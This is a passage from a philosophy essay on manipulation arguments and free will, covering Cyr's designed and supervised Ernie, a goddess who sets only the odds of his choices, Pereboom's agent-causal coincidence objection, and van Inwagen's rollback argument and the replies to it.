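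The obvious reason to judge the supervised Ernie differently is that he could have chosen otherwise. Cyr replies that the original argument then loses its force, because its complaint against compatibilism is only that determinism removes the ability to do otherwise, and Diana's role adds nothing to that complaint. He suspects that people are really troubled by the eeriness of someone using Ernie for her own ends without his knowledge, which happens in both stories.

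Kane's theory offers another basis for judging the two Ernies differently. In the deterministic story, Diana's work together with the rest of the universe is a sufficient cause of A. In the new story it is not, and Ernie's own choices have helped to make him the man who does A. This answers Cyr, who finds it implausible that Ernie is the source of his acts in one story but not in the other because he takes Diana to play the same role in setting up both. A compatibilist will object that Kane's condition of ultimate responsibility already assumes incompatibilism. That is a fair objection to using the condition to win compatibilists over, but a libertarian who accepts the condition can consistently draw this distinction.

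### Design or supervision

Diana does so many things in this story that it is hard to tell which of them would make Ernie unfree. One way to find out is to remove them one at a time.

The threat of obliteration is the easiest part of the case to remove. Ernie doesn't know about it, so it can't affect his deliberation, and Diana never carries it out. It resembles the idle device in Pereboom's example of Joe, the tax cheat. Cyr says his own case differs from examples like Joe's because Diana plays a part in what actually happens. The design and the arranged circumstances do play a part, but the threat doesn't. It makes Ernie's life sound horrifying, which could lead readers to call him unfree without giving them a reason to.

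The arranged circumstances affect what Ernie does, though each seems innocent on its own. If he had fallen ill by chance on the night of the party, nobody would excuse him for A because of that. De Marco and Cyr describe an example of Mele's in which Carl has resolved not to snack for six months. A manipulator gives him an extra urge to snack about once a day, which he can always resist, and he gives in about 5 per cent of the time. Mele finds it implausible that Carl's responsibility depends on whether such urges come from a manipulator or arise normally.

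Thirty years of interference may be different. Suppose Diana keeps away every friend who might have changed Ernie's mind and every book that might have made him question his values. Cyr, in criticising King, said that ordinary people in an indeterministic world have opportunities to reconsider their starting values, and Ernie would never get these. If anything in the story excuses him, it may well be this lack of opportunity.

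Without the threat and the interference, Diana builds the zygote that best suits her plan and then leaves Ernie alone. If he does A at thirty, he does it after a series of choices he could have made differently. A libertarian has little reason to call him unfree. Parents also pass on temperaments to their children and hope for certain results, and Diana is just better at it. Suppose that the zygote forms naturally, and that a goddess notices the child, likes the odds that he will do A, and supervises him exactly as Diana would have. This child seems no freer than Cyr's Ernie.

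If these reactions are right, most of the threat to Ernie's freedom comes from the supervision and very little from the design. This doesn't weaken Cyr's argument, which only requires that somebody manipulate Ernie. But the case is then weak evidence that designing an agent with open choices makes it less responsible.

### Whether an agent-cause can have a hidden controller

Kane could also deny that his theory counts the supervised Ernie as free. An agent has plural voluntary control only if nobody else controls him. If Diana controls Ernie, he lacks plural voluntary control, and the argument fails against Kane. If she only influences him, he may have it, but then it is less clear that he is unfree. Cyr could reply that a libertarian can't simply add "nobody else controls him" to a list of conditions, since a compatibilist could add the same words. The libertarian has to show that the nature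 of an undetermined choice prevents anyone else from controlling it.

Agent-causal theories are the most promising place to look for a libertarian reply to Cyr. He doesn't beg the question against them by stipulating that Ernie causes his own intention to do A, since anyone who wants to show that certain conditions are not enough for responsibility has to describe somebody who meets them. But if Cyr also assumes that Diana, Ernie's creator, got him to choose A, an agent-causal libertarian can reply that Ernie alone caused the choice, and that Diana got what she wanted because he happened to choose it freely.

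Harrison (2008), in *Modest libertarianism and clandestine control*, argues that agent-causal theories avoid the objection from hidden manipulation. Modest libertarian theories require indeterminism but no special kind of cause. According to Harrison, a compatibilist can't point to a relevant difference between these theories and agent-causal ones, and so has to accept that hidden manipulation is no problem for the modest theories either. This second argument works only against compatibilists, so a libertarian who believes that agent causation adds something important to indeterminism can't use it to defend the modest theories.

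O'Connor's own description of agent causation suggests a limit to this defence. As Cyr quotes him, an agent has the power to cause any of a range of intentions, and internal and external circumstances set the range. Diana has a great deal of influence over both kinds of circumstances. She can't cause Ernie's choice, but she can keep some intentions out of his range by keeping him from the party. If she does this for thirty years, she has considerable control over his life, even if he makes every choice himself. It is less clear that this excuses him for A if he could still have refrained when the time came.

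### How equal the costs are

Cyr has since qualified his result. In their 2024 survey, De Marco and Cyr say it is difficult to produce a version of his case in which the agent meets standard libertarian conditions but intuitively lacks responsibility. Without one, they write, parallel cases may even the score only for adults like Paru, and not for agents designed from the start. Giving Ernie more of the open choices that libertarians require makes him seem less like Diana's tool. Diana could supervise him more closely to offset this, but that puts those open choices at risk.

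*Free Will, Manipulation Arguments, and Sourcehood*, a University of Delaware thesis, discusses Cyr's argument and then uses manipulation to support impossibilism, the view that people like us can't be responsible whether or not determinism is true. It proposes that a manipulated agent's causal history could itself explain why he isn't responsible. Ordinary people in indeterministic worlds also have causal histories, so this would be the common factor that Cyr could not find in King's argument. But an impossibilist would also have to show that a history that leaves a choice open undermines responsibility as much as one that settles it, and Kane denies this.

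Cyr's criticism of King also gives a reason to doubt that libertarians and compatibilists face equally serious problems. Suppose everyone agrees that the supervised Ernie is unfree. A libertarian can add a condition on freedom that excludes him, for instance that nobody has spent years steering the agent's life. Ordinary people in an indeterministic world meet this condition, so she can still judge that they are free. A compatibilist who agrees that the original Ernie is unfree can add a similar condition, but then she has to explain why it matters that a goddess arranged the causes of his acts, when causes that nobody arranged would have determined them just as completely.

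The compatibilist can ask the libertarian a similar question: what if accidents, instead of Diana, had kept Ernie from the same parties, friends and books? If he is free then, the libertarian, like the compatibilist, has to explain why a goddess makes a difference. If he isn't, the libertarian has to accept that bad luck alone can take away a person's freedom. But the libertarian has this problem only for people with an extraordinary run of accidents, while the compatibilist's problem applies to everyone in a deterministic world.

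## A creator that sets only the odds

Cyr's Diana designs Ernie and then supervises him for thirty years, and the supervision seems to reduce his freedom more than the design does. The effect of the design alone would be clearer if Diana stopped once she had made the zygote. No published story isolates this possibility, so the following is a new case, which builds on the earlier example of the lost wallets.

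Diana is a goddess in an indeterministic world. She gives Ernie a conscience and a liking for money, and the strengths of the two fix the objective chance of each choice he makes about other people's property. During his life he finds twenty lost wallets. Each time he has reasons for keeping the wallet and for handing it in, and he can do either. As before, the chance that he keeps it is 0.9. Diana hopes he will keep all twenty, but she never arranges his circumstances, threatens him or otherwise intervenes. Suppose for now that his choices don't change his dispositions, so each choice is independent of the others.

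In this case, nothing settles whether Ernie keeps a wallet until he chooses. In a deterministic world, the past and the laws of nature would settle it beforehand, even if Diana knew only the odds.

### What Diana can count on

With a chance of 0.9 for each choice, the whole plan succeeds about 12 per cent of the time, as it did for the supervised Ernie. If Diana can raise the chance to 0.99, the plan succeeds about 82 per cent of the time. To be 95 per cent sure of all twenty thefts, she would need a chance of about 0.997 for each.

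The philosopher Alexander Pruss (2022) points out that if choices are independent and have the same odds, the probability of a particular sequence depends only on how many there are of each kind and not on their order. With *m* thefts and *n* wallets handed in, and a chance *p* of theft each time, the probability is

*p*^*m* × (1 − *p*)^*n*.

Ernie has a probability of about 1.4 per cent of handing in only the seventh wallet, and the same probability of handing in only the twelfth. The life Diana planned is therefore much more likely than any other single life, but she probably won't get it, because there are so many ways to depart from it. Ernie is more likely to hand in exactly two wallets (about 29 per cent) than none.

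Diana can be much surer of the result if she makes many agents. Suppose she makes a thousand Ernies and each finds one wallet. She should expect 900 thefts, with a standard deviation of about 9.5, and the chance that the number falls between 870 and 930 is about 99.9 per cent, even though she hasn't fixed what any one Ernie will do. Her original plan of twenty thefts by the same person also becomes very likely to succeed if she makes enough people. With 24 Ernies who each find twenty wallets, there is about a 95 per cent chance that at least one of them keeps every wallet.

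Saka argues in *Statistical Determinism* that a reliable total constrains the individuals who make it up. In his example, a statistical law gives each diner in a cafeteria a 60 per cent probability of overeating. A hundred people will eat there, and the first forty do not overeat. If a probability is just the proportion of cases in which something happens, the forty-first diner has to overeat, because otherwise the law would be false. By the same reasoning, once a hundred of Diana's thousand agents had handed in their wallets, all the others would have to steal.

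But Diana has given each choice its own objective chance rather than setting a quota. After a hundred Ernies have been honest, the next is as likely to be honest as the first was. The chance of exactly 900 thefts is only about 4 per cent. Some philosophers understand probability as a propensity of the single case. Saka objects that, on some versions of this view, experience could never tell us what the propensity is, because the conditions that produce it never recur. That is a serious problem for measuring such chances, but it doesn't show that the chances force anyone to do anything.

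### Whether the number makes a difference

Diana's control over the result clearly depends on the odds. It is less clear that Ernie's responsibility does.

Neal Tognazzini remarks that an agent can still be at a manipulator's mercy when the planned act is only 99 per cent probable. This suggests that slightly lowering the odds doesn't free the agent from the manipulator, which is convincing at 99 per cent. If Diana's planning means that the original Ernie is not the source of his theft, a one per cent chance that he won't steal doesn't make him the source.

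The remark is harder to apply at 0.5. Diana has given Ernie both his greed and his conscience, but she has no more reason to expect him to keep the wallet than to return it. Now suppose that the best zygote she can make has only a 0.01 chance of growing into a man who keeps a particular wallet, and he keeps it. Diana has got what she wanted, but it would be odd to say that he was at her mercy. So Tognazzini's worry seems to weaken as the odds fall. It need not stop at an exact point, because one person can be more or less at another's mercy.

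The worry also gives a strange result when Ernie does what Diana made unlikely. Suppose she makes theft 99 per cent probable and he hands in the wallet. He isn't carrying out her plan, so the worry gives no reason to deny him praise. If he had kept the wallet, however, her plan would supposedly have excused him. He could then earn praise but not blame for a single choice, although his dispositions were the same whichever way it went. We also admire an addict for resisting a craving and excuse him for giving in, but the strength of the craving explains that difference, and would do so even if nobody had designed him.

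Whether Diana is a source of the theft also depends on how causes work when they don't determine their effects. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes two models. On the first, Ernie's reasons cause there to be a 0.9 chance that he steals, and nothing causes the theft itself. Diana's causal influence then ends with the odds, even if they are 0.99. On the second, his reasons cause the theft if it happens, although they might have failed to. Her influence then runs through Ernie's greed to the theft whenever he steals, even if the chance was 0.01. So on both models, whether she is a cause of the theft doesn't depend on how likely it was. On the second model, her influence also runs through Ernie's conscience to his honesty when he doesn't steal, which makes her as much a cause of the acts she didn't want as of those she did.

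A libertarian can instead say that any real alternative is enough. *Why Free Will Remains a Mystery* treats free will as a dual power, which an agent exercises in performing a particular undetermined act. It contrasts this with the view of Eleonore Stump and Linda Zagzebski that determinism rules out responsibility because it prevents the agent from being the ultimate source of the act. Ernie has the dual power at odds of 0.99, 0.5 and 0.01, and nothing determines what he does in any of these cases. So on either view, determinism does not threaten his responsibility in any of them, whether he did the likely thing or the unlikely one.

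This position has an awkward consequence when the odds are very close to certainty. If Ernie's chance of keeping each wallet is 0.999999, Diana's plan for all twenty will fail about once in 50,000 lives. This Ernie could be fully responsible, but an Ernie whose chance is exactly 1, because his choice is fully determined, could not be, even if their lives matched in every detail. *The Disutility of Indeterminism*, a commentary on a 2025 defence of libertarian free will by Henry Potter and Kevin Mitchell, denies that this kind of difference could matter. It accepts that people have real causal powers but argues that indeterminism can't make their use of those powers any more up to them.

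A libertarian can reply that Ernie either has the power to choose otherwise or doesn't, and that the probability only measures how often he is likely to use it. A man who almost never lies may still be able to lie. This reply is reasonable, but it means that the power matters rather than the probability, since the Ernie who might collapse had the small chance without the power.

### Responsibility in degrees

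The view that responsibility comes in degrees seems as though it should fit the odds better. Perhaps Ernie is slightly responsible for a theft that Diana made 99 per cent probable, more responsible at 50 per cent, and almost fully responsible at 1 per cent. This would match how Tognazzini's worry fades as the probability falls.

An ordinary person does not deserve less credit or blame for an act just because she was very likely to do it. Someone of settled honesty may be 99.9 per cent likely to return a wallet, and people still give her credit for returning it. A thief is no less to blame if his greed makes him more likely to steal. When a high probability does seem to excuse someone, the reason is usually what makes the act likely, such as a craving that he struggles against. Two people can have the same 0.99 chance of stealing, one because he is addicted and needs the money for drugs, and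 the other because he enjoys stealing and sees no reason to stop. Most people would blame the second more.

There is also the question of when to measure the probability. McCall and Lowe, who defend the idea that reasons influence choices probabilistically, say that the chance of each option moves continuously while a person deliberates. It swings as new considerations occur to her and reaches zero or one with the decision. Ernie's 0.9 could be his chance when he first sees the wallet. Perhaps there is then an 80 per cent chance that he thinks of his unpaid rent, which settles the matter in favour of keeping it, and a 20 per cent chance that he doesn't, which leaves him evenly divided. These possibilities also give a total of

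0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.9.

In most such cases, a thought that happens to occur to Ernie makes his choice inevitable. In another version, the chance that he makes that choice stays at 0.9 until he decides. A libertarian would want to treat the two cases differently, although Diana sets the same odds at the start of both.

The philosophers who defend degrees of responsibility mostly tie them instead to agents' influence over their own character or motives. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Mele and Timothy O'Connor suggest that freedom and responsibility grow over time, as a person's own past choices increasingly shape what he is like. Carstensen argues in a thesis that agents who can make decisions about their own motives have an important kind of control over the randomness inside them. In Carstensen's view, this capacity reduces the problem of luck but doesn't remove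 it, so free will is best understood as a matter of degree.

On these views, Ernie's responsibility depends on whether he has done anything to make the odds what they are, and not directly on whether they are 0.99, 0.5 or 0.01. The Ernie whose dispositions never change would have little more responsibility for the twentieth theft than for the first, whatever the odds. Kane's self-forming actions would be one way for him to acquire more.

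Suppose instead that stealing is habit-forming. Ernie's first chance of handing in a wallet is 10 per cent, and each theft halves it, so that after one theft it is 5 per cent and after two it is 2.5 per cent. The chance that he keeps all twenty wallets is then

0.9 × 0.95 × 0.975 × … ≈ 0.81,

or about 81 per cent. Diana is almost as likely to succeed as if she had set every choice at 0.99. By the twentieth wallet, Ernie is nearly certain to steal, but he has become this sort of man partly through nineteen thefts that he could have refrained from. A philosopher who thinks responsibility grows through self-shaping can therefore consider him more responsible for the last theft than for the first, although the last was much more probable.

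Diana planned the habit too, and she would be counting on it, but it develops only if Ernie starts stealing. If he hands in the first few wallets, a similar tendency might make him steadily more honest. Her plan therefore depends heavily on his early choices, when she has the least control over him. Self-shaping gives him some independence, even though she set the rule by which it works.

If Diana makes a thousand Ernies, knowing that about nine hundred will steal, she can still be to blame for the thefts even though she didn't determine whether any particular Ernie would steal. But her blame doesn't necessarily reduce theirs, because blame isn't a fixed amount divided among the people responsible. When someone hires a burglar, for example, both of them are responsible for the burglary.

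### Luck in being who one is

In *The Zygote Argument is invalid*, Kristin Mickelson suggests that the best explanation of Ernie's lack of freedom in the original story may be his constitutive luck, that is, luck in the character and other qualities that make him who he is. He did not create himself, and indeterministic laws would not have changed that. Her diagnosis implies that comparing Ernies with different odds misses the problem they all share.

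Mickelson objected that the zygote argument doesn't show that determinism is why Ernie lacks freedom, but this left open what the reason is. She thinks the only way to defend a particular answer is to argue that some feature of the story best explains our judgment about it, and then to show that ordinary people share this feature. An incompatibilist says this feature is determinism, but constitutive luck is another candidate, and ordinary people have it too.

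She uses Galen Strawson's Basic Argument to show how constitutive luck could remove freedom even without determinism. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy sets it out, the argument begins with the premise that what you do results from how you are, mentally speaking. To be ultimately responsible for what you do, you must be responsible for being that way, which means you must have chosen to be that way for certain reasons. But then you must also have chosen to be the sort of person who would be moved by those reasons, and so on without end. Only someone who had created himself from nothing could meet this requirement, and that is impossible.

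Changing the laws of nature doesn't help with this regress. Ernie has no say over his dispositions, whether they determine the theft or make it 99 per cent, 50 per cent or 1 per cent probable. Even when he does what Diana made unlikely, he acts from the conscience she gave him. An ordinary child has no say over his temperament either, though nobody designed it. On this diagnosis, neither Diana nor determinism matters much to the original story.

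Mickelson can still explain why the story is set in a deterministic world. Deterministic laws make the problem easier to see, though they don't cause it, because they let us trace Ernie's act back to the properties of his zygote, over which he had no control. She also notes that Neil Levy, in *Hard Luck* (2011), considers stories much like Ernie's and concludes that constitutive luck removes the victims' responsibility whatever kind of causal laws they live under. Levy doesn't rely on Strawson's argument, so the diagnosis doesn't depend on the demand that people create themselves.

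If nobody could possibly be free, there is a surprising consequence for the zygote argument. Deterministic laws would not take away anyone's freedom in any possible world. On the standard interpretation of claims about possibility, it would then be false that determinism undermines free will, even though deterministic worlds contain no free agents. Mickelson borrows Levy's term "disappointed compatibilist" for someone who hoped that freedom could exist and can at least take comfort that determinism is harmless.

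She offers this as a possible reading and says that a full defence would take more work. One difficulty is that constitutive luck is the same in stories that people judge differently. Like the original Ernie, Kearns's rebellious Ernie did not make his own zygote, but Kearns expects few people to call him unfree. A defender of the luck diagnosis has to say that this reaction is mistaken. Cyr also disagrees that manipulation arguments are really about luck, and built his own case so that its force would not depend on luck.

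Libertarians have a more direct answer. In the odds-only case, Ernie's constitution accounts for the 0.9 probability but is compatible with either choice, so it doesn't fully account for what he does. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy attributes a reply of this kind to Randolph Clarke. Clarke says that the way an agent is can explain his choice without determining it, and that if the agent himself causes the choice, its complete source isn't an earlier state he had no part in producing. Mele instead replies that Strawson looks for freedom in the wrong place, because it belongs primarily to actions, and to characters only through the actions that shape them.

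Mickelson can still object to Mele's reply. If a theory locates Ernie's control in his reasons and the way they cause his choices, Mickelson can ask where those reasons came from, and the answer is Diana. The 10 per cent chance that Ernie's conscience prevails doesn't change that answer, since she supplied the conscience too. Clarke's reply has an advantage because it makes Ernie himself a cause, in addition to whatever Diana put into him. But it raises the problem of how such a cause can keep to the odds she set.

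### Agent-causes and preset odds

Pereboom explains why libertarians might want this further cause. In a passage that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes, he considers a theory on which events alone cause decisions, and supposes that the events make a decision about 50 per cent probable. They don't settle whether it will happen, and nothing else can. The agent seems to have no part in the final step. In *Responsibility, Agency, and the Disappearing Agent Objection*, Pereboom calls this problem the disappearing agent objection. Raising the probability to 0.99 wouldn't solve it, because the events would still leave the decision unsettled. An agent-cause would solve it by settling the decision himself.

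Pereboom then argues that agent-causes of this kind would not fit what science tells us. Runyan quotes his example in *Agent-causal libertarianism, statistical neural laws and wild coincidences*. It involves a large class of possible acts, each with a physical component, such as a brain event, that has about a 0.32 probability of happening given what went before. If statistical laws govern these components, we should expect them to happen close to 32 per cent of the time. But if agent-causes settle whether they happen, free agents must also choose these acts close to 32 per cent of the time. Pereboom thinks nothing could explain such a match. An agent-cause is distinct from the factors that incline him and can act against them at every opportunity. If his choices still conformed to those factors in the long run, the coincidence would be too wild to believe.

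The objection applies to Diana. She has made a thousand Ernies, each an agent-cause who decides for himself, and their greed and conscience give each a 0.9 chance of stealing. If between 870 and 930 of them steal, their independent decisions seem to have matched the figure she set by coincidence. If only 400 steal, she apparently failed to set the odds at 0.9.

Pereboom considers two ways out. In the first, reconciliation, agent-causes make choices that fit the statistical laws. He rejects this because the fit would be a coincidence. In the second, overriding, their choices produce departures from what the laws would lead us to expect. He thinks this is the libertarian's better option but doesn't find it credible, because there is no sign of such departures in our best scientific theories.

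Runyan defends reconciliation. He points out that a statistical model of the nervous system always leaves some of its behaviour unpredicted, even if the model includes every neural factor, which is what we should expect if the agent is a cause the model leaves out. He then argues that Pereboom's coincidence depends on a hidden assumption that the same prior probability applies on many occasions, whatever the agent does from one to the next. Runyan says there is no evidence that this is true of human action, and that findings in neuroscience suggest the opposite. If Ernie's choices continually alter his odds, there is no fixed probability that they must match by coincidence.

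This may be enough to answer an objection based on evidence about real brains. It is a weaker answer when Ernie's odds are stipulated to stay at 0.9. Even if Ernie's thefts are habit-forming, he has definite odds of stealing at each step, and the frequency of theft in a large group of Ernies at the same step should match those odds. Changing odds make the pattern more complicated, but someone who found the original match mysterious could ask about the new one.

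O'Connor gives a more fundamental reply, rejecting Pereboom's picture of the agent and his reasons as two separate influences. He holds that reasons structure the agent's own propensities to choose. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a similar theory, on which a person's desires, beliefs and intentions give him rational powers to will particular courses of action, and he wills freely when nothing determines him in one direction. On this view, the 0.9 probability of theft describes how strongly Ernie, the cause of the choice, is inclined to use his power to choose theft. His greed shapes that inclination and is not an outside force that an independent Ernie decides whether to go along with.

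If that is right, the match between the odds and the choices needs no more explanation than it does in other cases of chance. When a radioactive substance decays at about the rate its atoms' propensities make likely, nobody thinks the decays match a separate law by coincidence. Pereboom stresses that an agent-cause can refrain every time. O'Connor can accept this, because being able to do something is consistent with being extremely unlikely to do it. Ernie can hand in all twenty wallets, though the chance that he will is 0.1 to the twentieth power, or one in a hundred billion billion.

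On this answer, the more closely Ernie's reasons shape his power to choose, the more Diana can influence what he causes by choosing his reasons. She still can't cause the choice for him, and if he steals, he is the one who settles it. But agent causation then doesn't make his choices independent of the dispositions she gave him. An agent-causal libertarian who thinks that her design excuses him can therefore still think so. One who thinks that an undetermined choice of his own is enough for responsibility will say that he is responsible at all three odds, because he had such a choice at each.

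### Whether free choices have odds at all

Another way to avoid the coincidence is to deny that free choices have definite objective probabilities. Vicens (2015), in *Objective Probabilities of Free Choice*, examines two reasons libertarians assume that they do. One is the experience of deciding, in which each consideration seems to have a particular strength. The other is the wish to give reasons a place in the natural causal order. She argues that neither introspection nor the metaphysics of causation supports the assumption. Conti, in *Against an Argument for Objective Probabilities of Undetermined Choices*, also rejects the inference from stronger motivation to a particular probability. Lara Buchak has raised a related doubt when discussing a choice that is run again.

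O'Connor replied to Vicens in *Probability and Freedom* (2016), published in the same issue of *Res Philosophica*. He answers Pereboom by saying that the structure of an agent's propensities explains why the agent's choices keep to certain frequencies. His disagreement with Vicens matters for this answer. If reasons incline Ernie towards theft without giving it any particular probability, such as 90 per cent, they can't explain why about nine hundred Ernies out of a thousand steal.

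Stable frequencies give O'Connor less support than they seem to. Suppose researchers observe that 90 per cent of people in a town keep the wallets they find. Each person might have a 0.9 chance of keeping one, or nine tenths of them might be certain to keep it and the rest certain to hand it in. Even a very reliable figure for the group therefore doesn't reveal the chance of an individual choice. Introspection can't supply the number either. A person who feels much more tempted to keep a wallet than to return it can't tell from the feeling whether the chance of keeping it is 0.8 or 0.95.

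If Vicens is right, free choices don't have to match preset odds, but Pereboom's worry about physics remains. If statistical laws give the physical events in Ernie's brain definite probabilities, his choices must either fit those probabilities or depart from them. A libertarian who denies that the choices have odds of their own has to say that such laws don't cover the relevant events, and neither introspection nor a theory of causation can establish that claim about brains.

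The absence of definite odds would also be a practical problem for Diana. She could still make theft harder or easier for Ernie to resist by making him greedier or more conscientious, but she could not set the chance of theft at 0.9. Suppose the most she can do is ensure that the chance lies between 0.8 and 0.95 on each occasion, and no further fact makes it more exact. The chance that he keeps all twenty wallets then lies between about 1 per cent and 36 per cent.

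## A choice that is run again from the same starting point

If a free choice can have fixed odds, a designer such as Diana can set those odds. In 2000 Peter van Inwagen argued that an act with fixed odds can't be free. His argument, known as the rollback argument, is now one of the main versions of the luck objection. Van Inwagen believes in free will, but he thinks that determinism rules it out, and he has no good answer to his own argument about undetermined acts, so he calls free will a mystery.

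### Alice and the thousand replays

Alice has to choose between lying and telling the truth. She lies, and nothing determined that she would. Now suppose God returns the universe to exactly the state it was in just before her choice, lets events take their course, and does this a thousand times. Since the choice is undetermined, Alice will probably lie in some replays and tell the truth in others. Van Inwagen expects the proportion of lies to settle to a particular value as the replays go on. Buchak's *Free Acts and Chance* illustrates this with 35 lies in the first 100 replays, 326 in the first 1,000 and 3,076 in the first 10,000, which suggests that Alice lies about 30 per cent of the time.

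Buchak divides the argument into steps. In simplified form, they are:

1. If Alice's choice is undetermined, then over many replays the proportion of lies would very probably converge on a definite number.
2. If it would converge, then before Alice actually chose, there was a definite objective chance that she would lie, equal to that proportion.
3. An act that has a definite objective chance beforehand is not free.
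4. So if Alice's choice is undetermined, it is not free.

Step 2 is an inference to the best explanation, since a 0.3 chance of lying on each replay would explain why the proportion of lies settles at 30 per cent. The actual choice began from the same state as every replay, so it must have had the same chance.

Pruss (2022) objects that the replays can't be evidence against Alice's control. They could settle on a mixed proportion of outcomes, come out the same way every time, or never settle. If an unvarying result would count against her control, and a series that never settles would count against it or be neutral, then a mixed proportion can't also count against it, because evidence can't support the same conclusion however it turns out. This is a good answer to anyone who treats the replays as an experiment. But van Inwagen can say that they only illustrate what it means for Alice's choice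 to be undetermined, and that the problem already existed the first time she chose.

Van Inwagen supports step 3 with a story about a promise. A candidate for office asks a friend to keep quiet about something discreditable. God has told the friend that there is a 43 per cent chance he will reveal it. The friend doesn't seem to be in a position to promise silence. Van Inwagen thinks that anyone who believes he is able to keep silent should consider himself in a position to promise it, so the friend shouldn't believe he is able to keep silent.

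This inference looks weak, because to make a promise you need some confidence that you will keep it, and people can lack that confidence about things they are able to do. Someone who once stayed awake all night may be able to do it again without being in a position to promise it. The friend is also unusual because nothing he does will change the odds. An ordinary person could firmly resolve in the morning not to talk, and be much less likely to talk in the evening.

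Laura Ekstrom objects that "chance" has more than one meaning in the argument. Alice's lie was a matter of chance in the sense that its probability was below 1, but she told it intentionally and for a reason. An event is clearly unfree when it happens by chance in another sense, with no purpose behind it. In *Why Free Will Remains a Mystery*, Seth Shabo answers with a version of the argument that doesn't use the word "chance". He imagines Clara, who can accept a bet by turning a key on a machine that then lights a red or a white lamp at random. Which lamp lights is not up to her. Without her knowledge, scientists have put a device in her head that works half the time. When it works, it scrambles the signals in her brain as she decides whether to turn the key, which makes the two choices equally likely. When it fails, her own deliberation happens to leave them equally likely too.

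Few people would say that Clara's choice is up to her when the device has scrambled her brain. Shabo challenges libertarians to explain how it is up to her when the device fails. They can point out that her reasons cause her choice when the device fails, whereas a working device cuts the choice off from her reasons. This difference shows that the choice is Clara's in a way that the colour of the lamp isn't. It doesn't yet show that she controls whether she turns the key, because her reasons and everything else about her are the same in a replay in which she declines the bet.

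### Control without a guarantee

Christopher Franklin, a libertarian who thinks that only events cause choices, replies that the rollback argument puts the chance in the wrong place. Libertarians hold that it is undetermined which ability Alice exercises. Once she chooses to tell the truth, her choice can guarantee that she does. She would lack control if she exercised her ability to tell the truth and still had a 30 per cent chance of lying, but libertarians don't claim this. In Franklin's view, she controls the choice because her reasons cause it in the right way, and a cause doesn't have to make its effect inevitable.

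Franklin and Kane put the indeterminism in different places. Kane's businesswoman seems to do all she can and then wait to see which of her efforts succeeds. Franklin puts the indeterminism before she does anything, between her reasons and her choice.

Ishtiyaque Haji argues that an agent who can't ensure which act she will perform doesn't have enough control over it. Franklin argues that to ensure her choice, Alice would have to do something earlier that determined it. If this earlier act also had to be free, she would have needed to ensure it by a still earlier free act, and so on. Nobody whose life had a beginning could meet this requirement, even in a deterministic world, so failing to meet it can't show that indeterminism in particular is a threat.

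Franklin's argument shows that Haji asks for too much. But a libertarian also has to explain what indeterminism adds, since a determined Alice's reasons can cause her choice in the right way too. Balaguer (2023), in *Libertarianism*, defines libertarian freedom so that the indeterminacy has to produce or increase the agent's involvement in the choice. He describes a person whose desires always make her choices at least 99.99999 per cent probable. Her choices clearly come from her, but in spite of the indeterminacy, so she doesn't have the freedom libertarians want. Franklin answers that indeterminism gives Alice the opportunity to do otherwise. His critics reply that she also needs control over which opportunity she takes.

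In *Free Will and Luck*, Mele has Diana herself raise this worry. She is thinking of making agents whose decisions are undetermined. One of them judges that a certain act is best and decides to do it. In another possible world, with the same laws and the same past up to that moment, he makes the same judgment and decides against it. Nothing about his character, thoughts or efforts accounts for the difference, and Diana suspects that the difference is just luck.

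Franklin replies that the lack of an explanation for why someone did one thing rather than another doesn't show a lack of control, because what counts as an explanation, unlike control, depends partly on what the listener already knows. This point holds for explanations we can't give because of our ignorance or our audience's knowledge. But Mele's complaint is that no fact could explain the difference, even to someone who knew everything. Diana can reduce the problem by making her agents more likely to follow their own best judgment, but making this certain would remove the openness that libertarians think the agents need.

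### What settles the choice

Pereboom's disappearing agent objection applies to Alice too, since events that leave a 0.3 chance that she lies don't settle whether she will. Franklin answers that controlling an act isn't something an agent does in addition to performing it, so Alice settles whether to lie just by choosing. Pereboom would say that this only relabels an event that nobody settled. Van Inwagen, however, thinks that agent causation doesn't avoid the rollback argument, because if Alice were an agent-cause and God replayed her choice repeatedly, the proportion of lies would still converge.

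In *Libertarian Free Will and the Physical Indeterminism Luck Objection*, Dwayne Moore argues that if undetermined physical processes in a person's brain cause her choice, she doesn't control those processes. Someone who doesn't control the cause of an event doesn't control the event either. He concludes that the choice is a matter of luck for her, and that she is neither free nor responsible.

Moore argues that people don't control such processes. No one controlled the decay of an atom in a remote part of space billions of years ago, nor does anyone control the position of a particular electron on Earth today. Moore then turns to the brain, where channels in a neuron's terminal may or may not open to let in calcium, and this affects whether the neuron signals to the next one. Particles follow the same laws in a brain as anywhere else. A person can't find these channels by introspection,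 and if she could, she wouldn't know how to adjust them to get the decision she wanted.

The last step of the argument is the doubtful one. An atom in space has nothing to do with anybody's decision, but a process in the brain might be the person's act of deciding. A pianist controls her fingers without being able to find or adjust individual muscle fibres. If a woman's reasons for taking a job in another city are the brain processes that cause her decision, she doesn't need to control those processes from outside.

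Moore grants that on this view her reasons cause her decision, and he calls this passive control. He thinks responsibility also requires active control, which she has only if she controls whether her reasons cause the decision. He also objects that her reasons would affect the decision only through their physical properties and would contribute nothing of their own.

John Lemos has defended Kane against this objection, and Moore describes and answers his defence in *Lemos on the Physical Indeterminism Luck Objection*. Lemos agrees that passive control isn't enough, because a kleptomaniac's desires also cause his thefts, so he adds the usual compatibilist conditions. In his example, the wind blows Tom into another man, who is hurt, while Jerry bumps into the man on purpose. Jerry has a kind of control that Tom lacks, even if Jerry's act has a complete physical cause. Kane's businesswoman has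 this control over each of her two efforts, so Lemos thinks she settles the choice whichever effort succeeds. As for the reasons, he says that a single process can be both a neural event and an effort of will, and that we can truly explain the choice by describing the process either way.

Moore is surprised that a libertarian would rely on compatibilist control, since libertarians usually reject compatibilism because they think such control isn't enough. Pereboom and many libertarians excuse Professor Plum even though he meets the compatibilist conditions when the neuroscientists press their button. Moore says the luck comes from the remote past for compatibilists, and from events in the agent's own brain for libertarians who identify choices with brain processes.

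Kane can reply that, unlike the businesswoman, Plum had only one choice open to him and other people had arranged it. He can also question the demand for active control. If the businesswoman needed to control whether her reasons caused her decision, she would presumably do so through some other process in her brain, and Moore could ask whether she controlled that one. The same regress would arise if all the processes were deterministic, so Moore's objection doesn't show that indeterminism makes anyone less responsible. If it succeeds, it casts doubt on the responsibility of everybody whose choices have complete physical causes.

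### Chance during deliberation

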